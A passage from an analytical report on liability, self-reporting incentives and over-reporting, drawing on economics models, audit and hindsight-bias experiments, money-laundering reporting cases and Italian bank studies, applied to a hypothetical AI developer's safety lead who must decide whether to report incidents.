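To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose a tenth of transfers involve money laundering and the signal is right nine times in ten. Monitoring a transfer costs the bank $18, and reporting it costs $100. Suppose also that, given the cost of investigations, the government does best to investigate 82% of the transfers a selective bank reports and 2% of those it doesn't report.

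Takáts's formulas then give two limits for the fine. Below $20,000, monitoring costs the bank more than it saves. Above $410,000, the bank reports every transfer, even those that look innocent. An innocent-looking transfer still has a 1.2% chance of being laundering, and the government has a 2% chance of investigating it. With a fine of $410,000, the bank's expected loss from staying silent is therefore $100, the same as the cost of a report.

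Between these limits, the government prosecutes 74% of laundering. Without a fine, or with one above $410,000, it prosecutes only about 16%. It investigates about one transfer in six in all three situations, but the bank's reports help it choose which ones only when the bank reports selectively. Takáts called this rise and fall the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve on which tax revenue first grows with the tax rate and then shrinks. An excessive fine is worse than none because the bank also wastes money on monitoring and uninformative reports.

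A simple example shows the dilution. Suppose investigators can check 100 reports a year. If they receive 100 reports that contain eight true cases, they find all eight. If fear of punishment raises the total to 2,000 reports that contain ten true cases, and investigators check 100 at random, they find half a case on average. They would have to check 1,600 reports to find eight on average. These figures hold if all the reports look alike, as they do in the model. If a developer attached its logs and its own estimate of *s* to each report, a technically competent regulator could check the most suspicious cases first, and dilution would do less damage.

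Vague signals make it easier to set the fine too high. If the bank's signal is right only eight times in ten and the other assumptions stay the same, the workable range shrinks from $20,000–$410,000 to roughly $12,400–$83,500. A fine of $100,000 would then be reasonable for violations that are easy to recognise and excessive for technical ones. (Takáts's draft lists the lower limit as rising when signals become vaguer, but his formula makes it fall. The upper limit falls either way.)

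He also found that the fine should decrease as the harm from laundering increases. Greater harm leads the government to investigate more, so an unreported case is more likely to be discovered and the bank has more reason to fear the same fine. If the harm in the example were a fifth greater, the upper limit would fall to about $342,000. Lawmakers who respond to a more serious danger with heavier penalties and more inspections may therefore cause supervisors to over-report.

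Takáts's main remedy was to lower the fines. The usual economic case for very high penalties is about deterring criminals, but he regarded banks as honest informants and thought heavy fines distorted their information. He also proposed charging banks a fee for each report, because every additional report makes the others harder to use and a fee would make the bank take that into account. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole without weakening the incentive.

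A fee on each report becomes more important when reports are cheap. Suppose software reduces the cost of a report in the original example from $100 to $2. The fine must be at least $10,200 to make the bank monitor, but any fine above $8,200 makes it report every transfer, so no fine works. A fee of $8 brings the total cost of a report to $10, and any fine between $11,000 and $41,000 then works. Safety teams that use AI models to draft their incident reports could create the same problem for a regulator.

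These remedies suit an informant with nothing to hide, but a liable supervisor often has a lapse of her own to conceal. Suppose outsiders find half of all violations, and a lead who reports one would face a penalty of 30 for her own lapse. A fee that raises *r* from 1 to 5 then raises her threshold for reporting from 5% to 25%. Halving *L* from 100 to 50 silences her altogether, because she expects to lose only 25 by hiding a certain violation, less than the penalty of 30 she would face if she reported it. A regulator that lowers the penalty for silence must therefore also lower the penalty for what a report reveals, or it will lose the most important reports.

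Penalties for silence can also backfire when the audience is a company's investors. *Damages and Materiality* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) discusses a result by Dye in which a seller who hides bad news must later compensate the buyers. Buyers who expect compensation pay more when the seller is silent, so higher damages can make silence more attractive and reduce disclosure. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski modelled a firm over time and found that higher damages need not have this effect. As damages rise, managers may switch from disclosing only favourable news to disclosing everything they learn. They switch earlier if the courts set a higher bar for how significant the hidden news must be. Dye's effect requires an audience that pays a price based on what it expects to recover, so it applies to what a listed developer tells its shareholders but hardly at all to what a safety lead tells a regulator.

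### How large a discount for self-reporting

A safe harbour works by lowering *K*. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how low it should be. In their basic model, people know whether they have committed a violation, and the authority examines some of those who have not reported one. A violator who stays silent expects to pay the full penalty multiplied by the chance of examination. He reports himself if the smaller, certain penalty for doing so is no greater than that expected amount. In the notation above, the condition is *K* ≤ *d* × *L*, which is also the lead's condition when she is sure of the violation and reporting has no other downside for her.

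The best reduced penalty is exactly *d* × *L*, the chance of discovery times the full penalty. With a full penalty of 100, a violator who has a 50% chance of discovery should pay 50 if he comes forward. At a 10% chance he should pay 10, and at 1% he should pay 1. The violations that are hardest to find therefore need the largest discounts. The discount doesn't weaken deterrence, because a violator with a 10% chance of discovery already faced an expected penalty of 10 without it.

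The authority gains because it no longer has to examine those who report themselves. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies commit a violation and the authority examines one in ten. If all 200 violators report themselves, the authority can examine the remaining 800 companies at the same rate with 80 examinations instead of 100. Violators who dislike risk also benefit, since they pay a known amount. When the full penalty includes prison, the threat can persuade violators to report themselves and pay a fine, so fewer of them, or none, need to go to prison. Kaplow and Shavell showed that the relative advantage of self-reporting grows if examiners sometimes make mistakes, which they probably would with technical violations.

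Someone who has committed a serious violation might confess to a minor one and hope that the authority looks no further. To prevent this, Kaplow and Shavell proposed that the authority keep examining some of the people who report minor violations. Suppose the full penalty is 100, and the reduced penalties for those who report are 20 for copying another company's files and 5 for a late log review. The authority should examine 20% of those who report nothing, about 16% of those who report a late review and none of those who report copied files. A lead who copied files but admits only to a late review pays 5 and has a 16% chance of paying a further 95. Her expected total is 20, the same as if she had reported the copying, so she gains nothing by hiding it.

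Kaplow and Shavell gave several reasons why real violators still keep quiet. The discount may be too small, as they thought it often was, or violators may underestimate the risk of discovery or the penalty. Some know from their circumstances that discovery is unlikely. Others do not realise they have broken a rule, for instance because they do not know that a chemical they use is on the list of toxic substances. Similarly, a discount cannot persuade a lead to report an intrusion that nobody on her team has recognised.

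### When a safe harbour invites abuse

A single reduced penalty for self-reporting cannot suit every case if the chance of discovery varies. Suppose one incident has a 60% chance of being discovered by outsiders, another has a 10% chance, and the full penalty is 100. A reduced penalty of 40 would induce a report of the first incident only. A penalty of 10 would bring in both, but whoever was responsible for the first would then pay 10 instead of facing an expected penalty of 60. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, concluded that the best regime in these circumstances does not induce all violators to report, but that it is often worth inducing reports from those with a high enough risk of being caught. If he is right, deterring violations that are likely to be discovered means accepting that some well-hidden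 ones will go unreported.

Violators may also wait to see whether anybody notices. *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting* (Feess and Walzl) models offenders who learn more about their chance of being caught after the offence, before deciding whether to report. Suppose the lead first puts the chance of discovery at 50%, but will learn a month later whether it is 20% or 80%, each equally likely. With a full penalty of 100 and no safe harbour, she expects to pay 50. If a safe harbour with no deadline reduces the penalty to 50 for those who report, she can wait until she knows the chance. If it is 80%, she reports and pays 50. If it is 20%, she stays silent and expects to pay 20. The safe harbour therefore lowers her average penalty from 50 to 35, and she reports only half the time.

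A short deadline takes this option away if it expires before the lead learns more, and so does a discount that shrinks as evidence accumulates. Kaplow and Shavell argued that someone who confesses should receive a large reduction in punishment if the police have little evidence and a small one if the police already have a strong case. Under that rule, the lead would be forgiven almost completely if she reported on the day her engineer wrote to her, and much less if she reported after the other company had complained.

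Sometimes several people know about a violation. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, Landeo and Spier (2018) studied policies that base each person's discount on the order in which they report. They found that the resulting race to report speeds up detection and strengthens deterrence. Under such a policy, the engineer who read the logs and the lead who received his message would each have to worry that the other might report first.

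Reporting also makes concealment pointless. In *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, Innes (2001) listed as one advantage of self-reporting that people who come forward do not spend money on lowering their risk of being caught. A safety lead can lower that risk cheaply, for example by keeping logs for only a week.

A safe harbour can also encourage over-reporting. If it covers every case the lead reports and the law still punishes silence heavily, each report protects her from liability and she loses only *r* by making it. She is then in the first row of the table, with a threshold of 2%, and will report almost anything. Conditions on the quality of a report, or Takáts's fee, would make it less attractive to report just for protection, but they would also discourage some useful reports.

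None of this gives the lead a reason to look for violations. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies Arlen's perverse effect in firms that must investigate a problem before they can correct it. It cites the Coors brewery in Colorado, which learned from an expensive internal review that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. The state sought more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would never have known about without the review.

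The problem remains even if the fine is exactly right for a firm that has already investigated. Suppose a leak does $100,000 of harm and costs $60,000 to fix. The regulator discovers it half the time if the firm has investigated and a tenth of the time if it has not. With a fine of $200,000, a firm that knows about the leak expects to pay $100,000 if it leaves the leak unrepaired, so it spends the $60,000 to fix it. But a firm that never investigates expects to pay only $20,000, so it would not investigate even if doing so were free. Society then loses $40,000, the difference between the harm and the cost of the repair.

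Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed a higher fine for firms that have not investigated. In this example it would be $1 million, so a firm that did not look would also expect to pay $100,000. Firms that had looked would avoid the higher fine whether or not they disclosed or corrected what they found. Regulators can seldom observe how hard a firm has looked, so the two economists suggested proxies, such as how the regulator discovered the violation and whether the firm disclosed or corrected it. A regulator could ask a frontier developer for records of log reviews, but performative monitoring produces those records too.

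The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since 1995 offered a safe harbour to companies that discover violations voluntarily, disclose them promptly, correct them and prevent them from recurring. The agency waives the whole punitive part of the fine if a systematic audit uncovered the violation, and 75% of it otherwise. It can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. The deadline for disclosure was originally 10 days and was later extended to 21. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that have caused or may cause serious harm.

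Companies have mostly used the policy to report minor matters. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations disclosed under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. Failures of reporting and record-keeping made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations, but only 17.0% of those the agency found. The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 511 violations for failing to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. Even without the policy's discount, fines would have been smaller for the disclosed violations.

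The comparison does not show what companies found and kept to themselves. Internal auditors may come across more missing paperwork than illegal emissions, while the agency's inspectors concentrate on emissions. But the pattern is what the illustration predicts when *K* is close to zero for trivial violations and stays high for grave ones. The exclusion of serious harm has that effect. Under a similar clause in an AI law, the safety lead would get no discount for the copied files if the regulator thought the break-out might have caused serious harm.

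## Controlled experiments on liable managers, hindsight and auditors

The models of monitoring and reporting assume that people respond to a penalty as a careful calculation would predict, and that courts make errors of a known size. Experimenters can test such assumptions by asking volunteers or professionals to act as the manager, judge or auditor and changing one condition at a time.

### A fine shared with the manager

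Wu and Bayer (2025), in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, tested whether a team cheats less when its manager has to pay part of the fine. Their motivating examples were coaches who press athletes to take drugs and companies such as Volkswagen, where senior executives directed engineers who built devices to cheat on emissions tests.

At the University of Adelaide, 248 people played in teams of one contestant and one manager. In each of twenty rounds, two teams competed for a prize of 90 units. Both members of a team first said whether they wanted it to cheat, and a computer carried out one member's choice at random. The contestants then chose how much effort to pay for. More effort won a larger share of the prize, and cheating made each unit of effort count double. The contestant kept two thirds of the team's winnings and the manager one third. An audit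 caught a cheating team one time in four.

Wu and Bayer varied the size of the fine (55 or 65 units) and who paid it. The contestant paid all of it under individual liability, and the manager paid a third of it under joint liability.

Their theory predicted that joint liability would help with the high fine but backfire with the low one, tempting the contestant to cheat without deterring the manager. If contestants choose the efforts the theory predicts, cheating earns the manager 5 extra units whatever the other team does. Under joint liability, he expects to pay about 5.4 units when the fine is high and 4.6 when it is low, so only the high fine should deter him. The contestant gains between 8.3 and 11.7 units from cheating, depending on whether the other team cheats too. If she pays the whole fine, she expects to lose at least 13.8 units, so she should never cheat. When the manager pays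 a third, her expected loss falls to 10.8 units with the high fine and 9.2 with the low one, which is sometimes less than she gains by cheating.

| Who pays, and the fine | Predicted cheating | Observed cheating | Contestants who wanted to cheat | Managers who wanted to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contestant alone, 65 | 50% | 61% | 42% | 80% |
| Contestant alone, 55 | 50% | 62% | 45% | 80% |
| Both, 65 | 25% | 53% | 50% | 56% |
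| Both, 55 | 75% | 62% | 62% | 62% |

Cheating was 8 percentage points lower under joint liability when the fine was high, but the same under both rules when it was low. Managers wanted to cheat much less often once they had to pay something, and the size of the fine hardly affected them. Contestants wanted to cheat more often because they now paid less, and with the low fine this offset the change among managers. A fifth of managers chose honesty even when they paid nothing and could only gain from cheating. Some supervisors evidently dislike violations for their own sake, as Buechel and Muehlheusser's model allows.

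To make the predicted backfiring more likely, Wu and Bayer added two treatments with a fine of 40, for which the theory predicted that joint liability would double cheating from 50% to 100%. The observed rates were 58% under individual liability and 63% under joint liability, and the difference was not statistically significant in either half of the experiment. Each of the four main treatments had only 14 to 17 independent groups of four players, so a small backfiring effect could have gone unnoticed, but an effect as large as the theory predicted was very unlikely to.

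The evidence that joint liability reduces cheating is weaker than Wu and Bayer's conclusion suggests. Overall cheating did not differ between the liability rules in the first ten rounds. In the last ten, joint liability with the high fine reduced it by an estimated 11 percentage points, but this was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.073). A clearer result from those later rounds is that neither member wanted to cheat in about 35% of the teams with joint liability and the high fine, significantly more than in any other main treatment.

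In Wu and Bayer's experiment, the manager helps decide whether the team cheats. He never searches for a hidden violation, cannot change the audit's chance of finding one, and has nothing to report. He is more like an executive who pushes for an early release than a safety lead who doesn't read her logs. He also faces strict liability, so he still pays his third when the audit catches the team, even if he voted for honesty and the computer picked the contestant's wish to cheat. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a diligence standard makes supervisors look harder for violations.

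Joint liability also kept the total fine the same and moved part of it from the contestant to the manager, which is why contestants became bolder. A law that fined the safety lead in addition to any penalties her engineers and employer already faced would not weaken their incentives in this way.

### Judging a precaution after the accident

A diligence standard needs someone who can judge, after an incident, how much care was reasonable before it. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how well people do this.

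In the experiment, 76 Stanford undergraduates judged whether the city of Duluth should employ someone to watch a new drawbridge in winter, when ice or a loose boat might lodge under it and cause a flood. An operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. The students were therefore told that the precaution was reasonable if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

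One group followed a planning hearing set before any flood. The others followed a trial set after the city had decided against an operator, a barge had lodged under the bridge, and the flood had damaged a bakery. The same six witnesses gave nearly identical evidence in both settings. A meteorologist, for example, testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but never the height of the new bridge.

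At the hearing, 76% of the students chose not to hire the operator. At the trial, 57% of a second group held the city liable for negligence because it had not hired one, although the judge had told them to consider only what the city knew when it decided.

About half of the students at the trial also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. Of these students, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning.

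The students decided alone, without a jury's discussion, and nobody told them which side had to prove its case. People may also be inclined to assign blame at a trial but not at a planning hearing. Kamin and Rachlinski replied that this would make no difference to a defendant, whose reasonable decision would look indefensible in court either way. They also cited earlier research in which adults called for jury service showed the same bias as students.

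A judge in the safety lead's case would have a harder task than these students, who knew the cost of the precaution, the size of the damage and sixty years of river levels. A developer may have no comparable record of how often models escape through an open connection. Hindsight might well distort the judge's verdict even more, although Kamin and Rachlinski did not test technical evidence.

They expected potential defendants to respond by spending more on safety than it is worth. Under Calfee and Craswell's model of uncertain standards, that prediction holds when incidents are reliably discovered, but a lead who expects half of them to stay hidden may become less careful instead.

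*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* explains that either hindsight bias or outcome bias could produce such harsh verdicts. Outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless. The lead could counter hindsight bias by showing the judge how many harmless log lines looked just like the important one, but that might do little to persuade a judge who assumes that a careful team would have had no incident.

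An accident can nevertheless be fair evidence of carelessness. *Hindsight Evidence* treats the outcome of a decision as possible evidence of its quality, and criticises courts for having no systematic way of using such evidence. In an invented example, half of all safety leads are careful and have a 1% chance of a serious incident each year, while the other half are careless and have a 4% chance. Four in five leads who have an incident will then be careless, so a judge who knew nothing else would be right to suspect carelessness.

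If the judge knew exactly what the manager had done and could evaluate it, he would learn nothing more about her conduct from the incident. But in a technical case, he may have her records and still be unable to tell a good log review from a poor one. He then has a legitimate reason to give weight to the outcome, and it is hard to tell whether he has given it too much.

One remedy for hindsight bias is to split the trial, so that the jury rules on the defendant's care before it learns what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only complete remedy, but they saw enormous practical difficulties, partly because jurors would guess that there had been an accident. A regulator might find it easier to withhold the outcome. It could show outside experts the records of ten safety leads, only some of whom had an incident, and ask which leads had reviewed their logs adequately, without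 revealing who had the incidents.

### Checks that find nothing

A court usually hears about the checks a supervisor failed to make, while her employer mostly sees checks that took time and found nothing.

In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated a 2016 experiment on how accounting firms treat such checks. They asked 89 audit seniors, who supervise junior auditors, to rate a junior called Sam. Sam noticed that a division's revenue had grown by 7% while its workforce and production space had shrunk by about a fifth. Sam investigated, did extra tests and went over budget. In both versions of the story, the division had moved some operations abroad. Its accounts were correct in one version, while in the other Sam found that the overseas operation had recorded revenue too early.

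The seniors rated Sam on a scale from −5 to +5, where 0 meant that Sam had met expectations. The average rating was 3.3 when Sam found an error and 1.7 when the accounts were correct, although the warning sign and Sam's response to it were the same in both cases. The 2016 experiment, with 96 seniors from a single firm, had produced almost identical averages under the most similar conditions.

The researchers could not remove this gap. In 2016, it persisted even when Sam had consulted the senior extensively, or when the client's audit committee strongly supported the auditors. In 2019, half of the seniors saw a note in the budget file that described the warning sign and cited the auditing standards behind the extra tests. When Sam found nothing, seniors who saw the note seemed somewhat more willing to see the extra hours as a normal cost of the audit, but they gave Sam practically the same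 rating as seniors who had not seen it.

Sam exceeded expectations in both versions, so the lower rating was a smaller reward, although Brazel and colleagues described it as a penalty. They did not ask anyone to rate a junior who had ignored the warning sign, so the experiment does not show whether an ambitious junior would do better to ignore it.

The gap matters more when violations are hard to recognise, because more checks then find nothing. If half of Sam's checks uncovered an error, the average rating would be about 2.5. If only 3% of the log anomalies an engineer investigated were violations, the engineer's average would be about 1.7 on the same scale. The safety lead may want her engineers to investigate such anomalies because she fears liability, while they learn from the performance reviews she gives them that doing so is seldom rewarded.

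Rewarding auditors for justified checks that find nothing can backfire, as Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* Their abstract, which Shipman (2021) reproduced for North Carolina State University, reports three experiments. Auditors regarded a reward for a fruitless check as an unexpectedly good result and then avoided risks that might spoil it. On later tasks they responded less to warning signs and were less willing to tell their managers about severe ones. When a supervisor rewarded such checks consistently, auditors became less averse to risk and more sceptical. A safety lead who wants to hear bad news would therefore need to reward such checks consistently, because an occasional bonus could make her engineers more reluctant to report it.

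A diligence standard is meant to hold a supervisor accountable for her process, so that she must justify how she reached a decision, whereas strict liability holds her accountable for the outcome. The students at the trial and the audit seniors were both supposed to judge a process, but the outcome influenced them anyway. Both results support the earlier concern that a diligence standard can work much like strict liability in practice.

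Evaluators might do better if they had to answer for their own evaluations. Brazel and colleagues drew on a framework by the accounting researcher Jane Kennedy, which separates errors caused by too little effort from errors caused by missing knowledge or poor memory. Accountability may reduce errors of effort, but errors of knowledge call for better information. The note in the budget file supplied information but didn't work, so the researchers suggested that the seniors might not be trying hard enough and that accountability could help.

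Earlier research on hindsight bias is less encouraging. Kamin and Rachlinski reported that urging people to try harder had not worked, nor had rewarding them for unbiased answers. Some experimenters had reduced the bias, but not eliminated it, by making people give reasons why events could have turned out differently. Kamin and Rachlinski suggested requiring jurors to write such reasons on the verdict form, which goes further than the judge's warning they had tested. A regulator could require the same of officials who decide whether a safety lead was diligent.

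### Repeating the auditors' measurements in Gujarat

An authority can also judge monitors by repeating some of their measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories with a high potential for pollution must send the regulator a yearly environmental audit.

The factories chose and paid their own auditors. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could already lose his certification and have his reports for other clients declared void. But the regulator believed the reports were useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 for a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. In the reporting model, the penalty *L* was large but the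 chance of discovery *d* was close to zero.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
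- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

At plants under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit. When the colleges measured the same pollutant at these plants, 59% of readings exceeded the limit. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would pass and still look plausible. Fewer than a fifth of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

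The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants under the new rules. The change therefore cannot be due only to more honest firms joining the scheme.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because water pollution fell. A few very high readings at plants under the old rules account for much of this average. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they gave reasons to think the extreme values were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. Duflo and colleagues noted that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the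 limit, so honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report had serious consequences.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each part separately. They argued that the parts depend on each other. Repeated measurements give an auditor little reason to be honest if factories can still hire whoever is most lenient, and assigning auditors at random achieves little if the fee does not cover the work. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

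The experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors and made their errors much easier to discover. Reports became far more accurate, although no one faced new personal liability or a heavier penalty for lying. This gives a regulator with a limited budget a reason to spend on discovering false reports before raising the penalties for them. But the auditors were outsiders, and the safety lead works for the company she monitors, so paying her from a central fund would change her job much more than it changed theirs.

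A regulator could still have outside engineers reread a random fifth of her logs. They would find intrusions that her team had missed or concealed, but not those that left no trace or that the engineers also failed to recognise. Repeating a pollution reading is easier, because standard equipment can measure the same chimney again. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer or regulator secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. Planting harmless violations in the lead's logs, as suggested earlier, would apply that idea, but it would show only how well her team finds violations like the planted ones.

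## Bank reports of suspicious transactions

Banks in many countries have had to report suspected money laundering since the 1990s, and this is the duty Takáts modelled. Economists can therefore compare thousands of reports from hundreds of banks, which nobody can yet do for AI developers. Banks send their reports to a government office called a financial intelligence unit. In most countries, its analysts pass the promising ones to police or prosecutors.

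In the United States, a money transfer company must report transactions of $2,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that somebody is using its system for crime, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Sues Thomas E. Haider, Former Chief Compliance Officer*. The company must report within 30 days of detecting the relevant facts. "Reason to suspect" also covers a company that overlooked obvious signs, so the duty resembles a diligence standard.

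A chief compliance officer is normally responsible for making sure the company files these reports. Federal law lets the Treasury fine her as well as the company, but only if she broke the rules "willfully". According to *Keeping Compliance Authority Responsible*, a commentary by the law firm Thompson Hine, the government can prove willfulness by showing reckless disregard or willful blindness. A compliance officer who carelessly missed a suspicious transfer could therefore make her company liable without being liable herself.

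### Thomas Haider and MoneyGram

MoneyGram's customers send money through independently owned outlets, such as convenience stores and internet cafés. Swindlers used some of these outlets to collect money from people, many of them elderly, who believed they had to pay a fee to receive lottery winnings or a loan. Thomas Haider was MoneyGram's chief compliance officer from 2003 to May 2008. According to FinCEN, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, he oversaw the Fraud Department, which collected the victims' complaints, and the department responsible for compliance with the reporting law.

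In 2006 and 2007, Fraud Department staff proposed a policy for disciplining or dropping outlets with a high risk of fraud. The Sales Department objected, and MoneyGram adopted no such policy while Haider was there. In April 2007, the director of fraud gave Haider and other managers spreadsheets on 49 Canadian outlets that his department wanted to drop. These outlets accounted for about 58% of the fraud reported in MoneyGram transfers to Canada over the previous six months. James Ugoh owned or ran four of them. Customers had filed 150 fraud complaints about those four, with losses of more than $300,000. Ugoh later pleaded guilty to fraud-related crimes and admitted that almost all the money his outlets received came from fraud.

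Haider had the final authority to drop outlets, but the Sales Department resisted and he kept the vast majority of the 49. He also organised the company's programme so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally did not receive the Fraud Department's figures on each outlet. MoneyGram filed no reports on many of the outlets with unusually large numbers of complaints. Haider accepted responsibility for this conduct in a settlement that the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in May 2017 (*Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*).

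MoneyGram had agreed to forfeit $100 million in 2012. Two years later, FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider, and the government asked a court to enforce it and to bar him from working for any financial institution. He replied that the law required companies, not individuals, to run an anti-money-laundering programme. In *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Thomas E. Haider* (2016), Judge David Doty of the federal district court in Minnesota rejected this argument because the statute's penalty clause names officers and employees. FinCEN contended that it could have sought $25,000 a day for 190 days without an adequate programme ($4.75 million), plus up to $25,000 for each of more than 40 reporting violations. Haider settled, agreeing to pay $250,000 and to stay out of compliance work at money transfer companies for three years, so no court decided whether he had acted wilfully. Prosecutors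 did not announce whether an insurer or a former employer would reimburse him.

The settlement came ten years after Haider received the spreadsheets. In 2007 he faced immediate objections from the Sales Department, while a personal fine must have seemed remote. Even in 2017, CM Trade Law's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017) described the penalty as apparently the largest FinCEN had ever imposed on an individual. The case also appeared to be the first in which the agency had pursued anyone for mismanaging a compliance programme of this kind.

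Haider's staff had already found the suspicious outlets and explained the problem to him, so his case concerns a supervisor who ignored warnings, not one who failed to look. The spreadsheets that warned him also became evidence that he knew, which gives a manager in his position a reason not to commission such an analysis. Arlen found that firms have the same reason. In the earlier example of the AI developer, the engineer's message to the safety lead is likewise both a warning and evidence that she knew. Before the safety lead receives it, she is at most careless, but if she then does nothing for weeks, she may well be reckless.

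### How Italian banks responded to inspections

One case cannot show how other supervisors behave when the authorities become stricter. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) studied this at Italian banks in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*. They had access to confidential records because they worked for the Bank of Italy and its financial intelligence unit, the two authorities whose inspections they were evaluating.

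The data cover 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, when Italian banks filed about 113,000 reports. Inspectors visited 325 of them, and 192 inspections led to action, from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. In 77 of these, the problems included the reporting of suspicious transactions.

Inspected banks filed an average of 22 reports a quarter before a visit and 40 afterwards. This comparison greatly exaggerates the effect of inspections, partly because the figures for the later quarters come from banks that were larger on average. Gara and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences. They took the change in each inspected bank's reports from the quarter before the visit to the quarter after it, and subtracted the change at uninspected banks over the same period. If an inspected bank went from 20 reports to 25 while uninspected ones went from 20 to 21, the estimated effect would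 be four reports.

In their preferred version, they also gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, type, region and past reporting. The characteristics they matched included an index of how well each bank had been reporting in 2011. Inspectors had not used this index to choose which banks to visit.

Gara and colleagues measured the quality of each report with two ratings, one from the bank that filed it and one from the intelligence unit, which relied on an algorithm and its analysts' judgement. They counted a rating of 3 or more on a scale up to 5 as high risk.

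| Reports | Average per bank and quarter | Estimated change after an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.0 | +3.6 (18%) |
| High risk, according to the intelligence unit | 10.0 | +1.7 (17%) |
| Low risk, according to the intelligence unit | 10.0 | +1.6 (16%) |
| High risk, according to the bank | 12.9 | +2.2 (17%) |
| Low risk, according to the bank | 7.0 | +0.5 (7%) |

Banks varied widely around the average of 20. The median bank filed two reports a quarter and the busiest filed 3,900. In a simpler version of the analysis, inspections added about two reports a quarter at banks with a below-median value of transactions and nearly eight at the others. The preferred estimate also implies that an inspection made a bank 8 percentage points more likely to file at least one report in a quarter, but the simplest of the three models showed no significant change in that probability.

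In Takáts's "crying wolf" model, excessive fear of punishment leads banks to send the authorities many weak reports. If that had happened here, the share of reports that the intelligence unit considered high risk should have fallen. It rose by about 3 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Investigators received more high-risk reports and more of the others, in much the same proportions as before.

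After an inspection, the share of reports that banks themselves rated as high risk rose by about 7 percentage points, but the intelligence unit saw no comparable improvement. Gara and colleagues suggested that banks may have worked harder and sincerely believed they were finding riskier transactions, or may have wanted to look more diligent. The second explanation would be a mild form of performative monitoring, and researchers who relied only on the banks' ratings would have mistaken it for better reporting.

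Gara and colleagues found that inspections had little effect unless they led to action by the authorities. An inspection without action added about one report a quarter, which could be due to chance. Action added a further four and raised the probability of filing any report by about 20 percentage points. This fits with banks responding to the prospect of punishment. But inspectors took action where they found shortcomings, so these banks also had the most room to improve, and a letter explaining what they had missed may have helped them as much as the threat did.

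The result is consistent with Takáts's model, in which a heavier penalty improves the information banks provide until the penalty becomes excessive. It suggests that Italian banks in 2012 and 2013 had not reached that point. Banks in a country with much larger fines might have passed it, and the same inspections could do harm there.

The comparison also stops one quarter after each inspection, so banks may have relaxed again later. The intelligence unit's rating is an early judgement of how promising a report looks. Gara and colleagues did not follow the cases into court, so the new reports may have led to few prosecutions.

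### False alarms after Italy's reform

In 2009, Italy began requiring banks to judge risk themselves from what they knew about each customer, instead of applying standard criteria. Regulators call this a risk-based approach. In *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) studied the years from 2009 to 2012 and concluded that Italian bankers were probably over-reporting.

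They began with a model in which banks, like the safety lead earlier, have a threshold for reporting. They compared the false alarms it produces with the misses, which are launderers the bank does not report. In the following invented figures, 100 of every 1,000 transactions involve laundering, whatever threshold the bank chooses.

| Bank's threshold | Launderers reported | Innocent customers reported | Gap between them | False alarms and misses per 1,000 transactions |
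|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 40% | 55 points | 365 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 70 points | 110 |
| High | 60% | 3% | 57 points | 67 |

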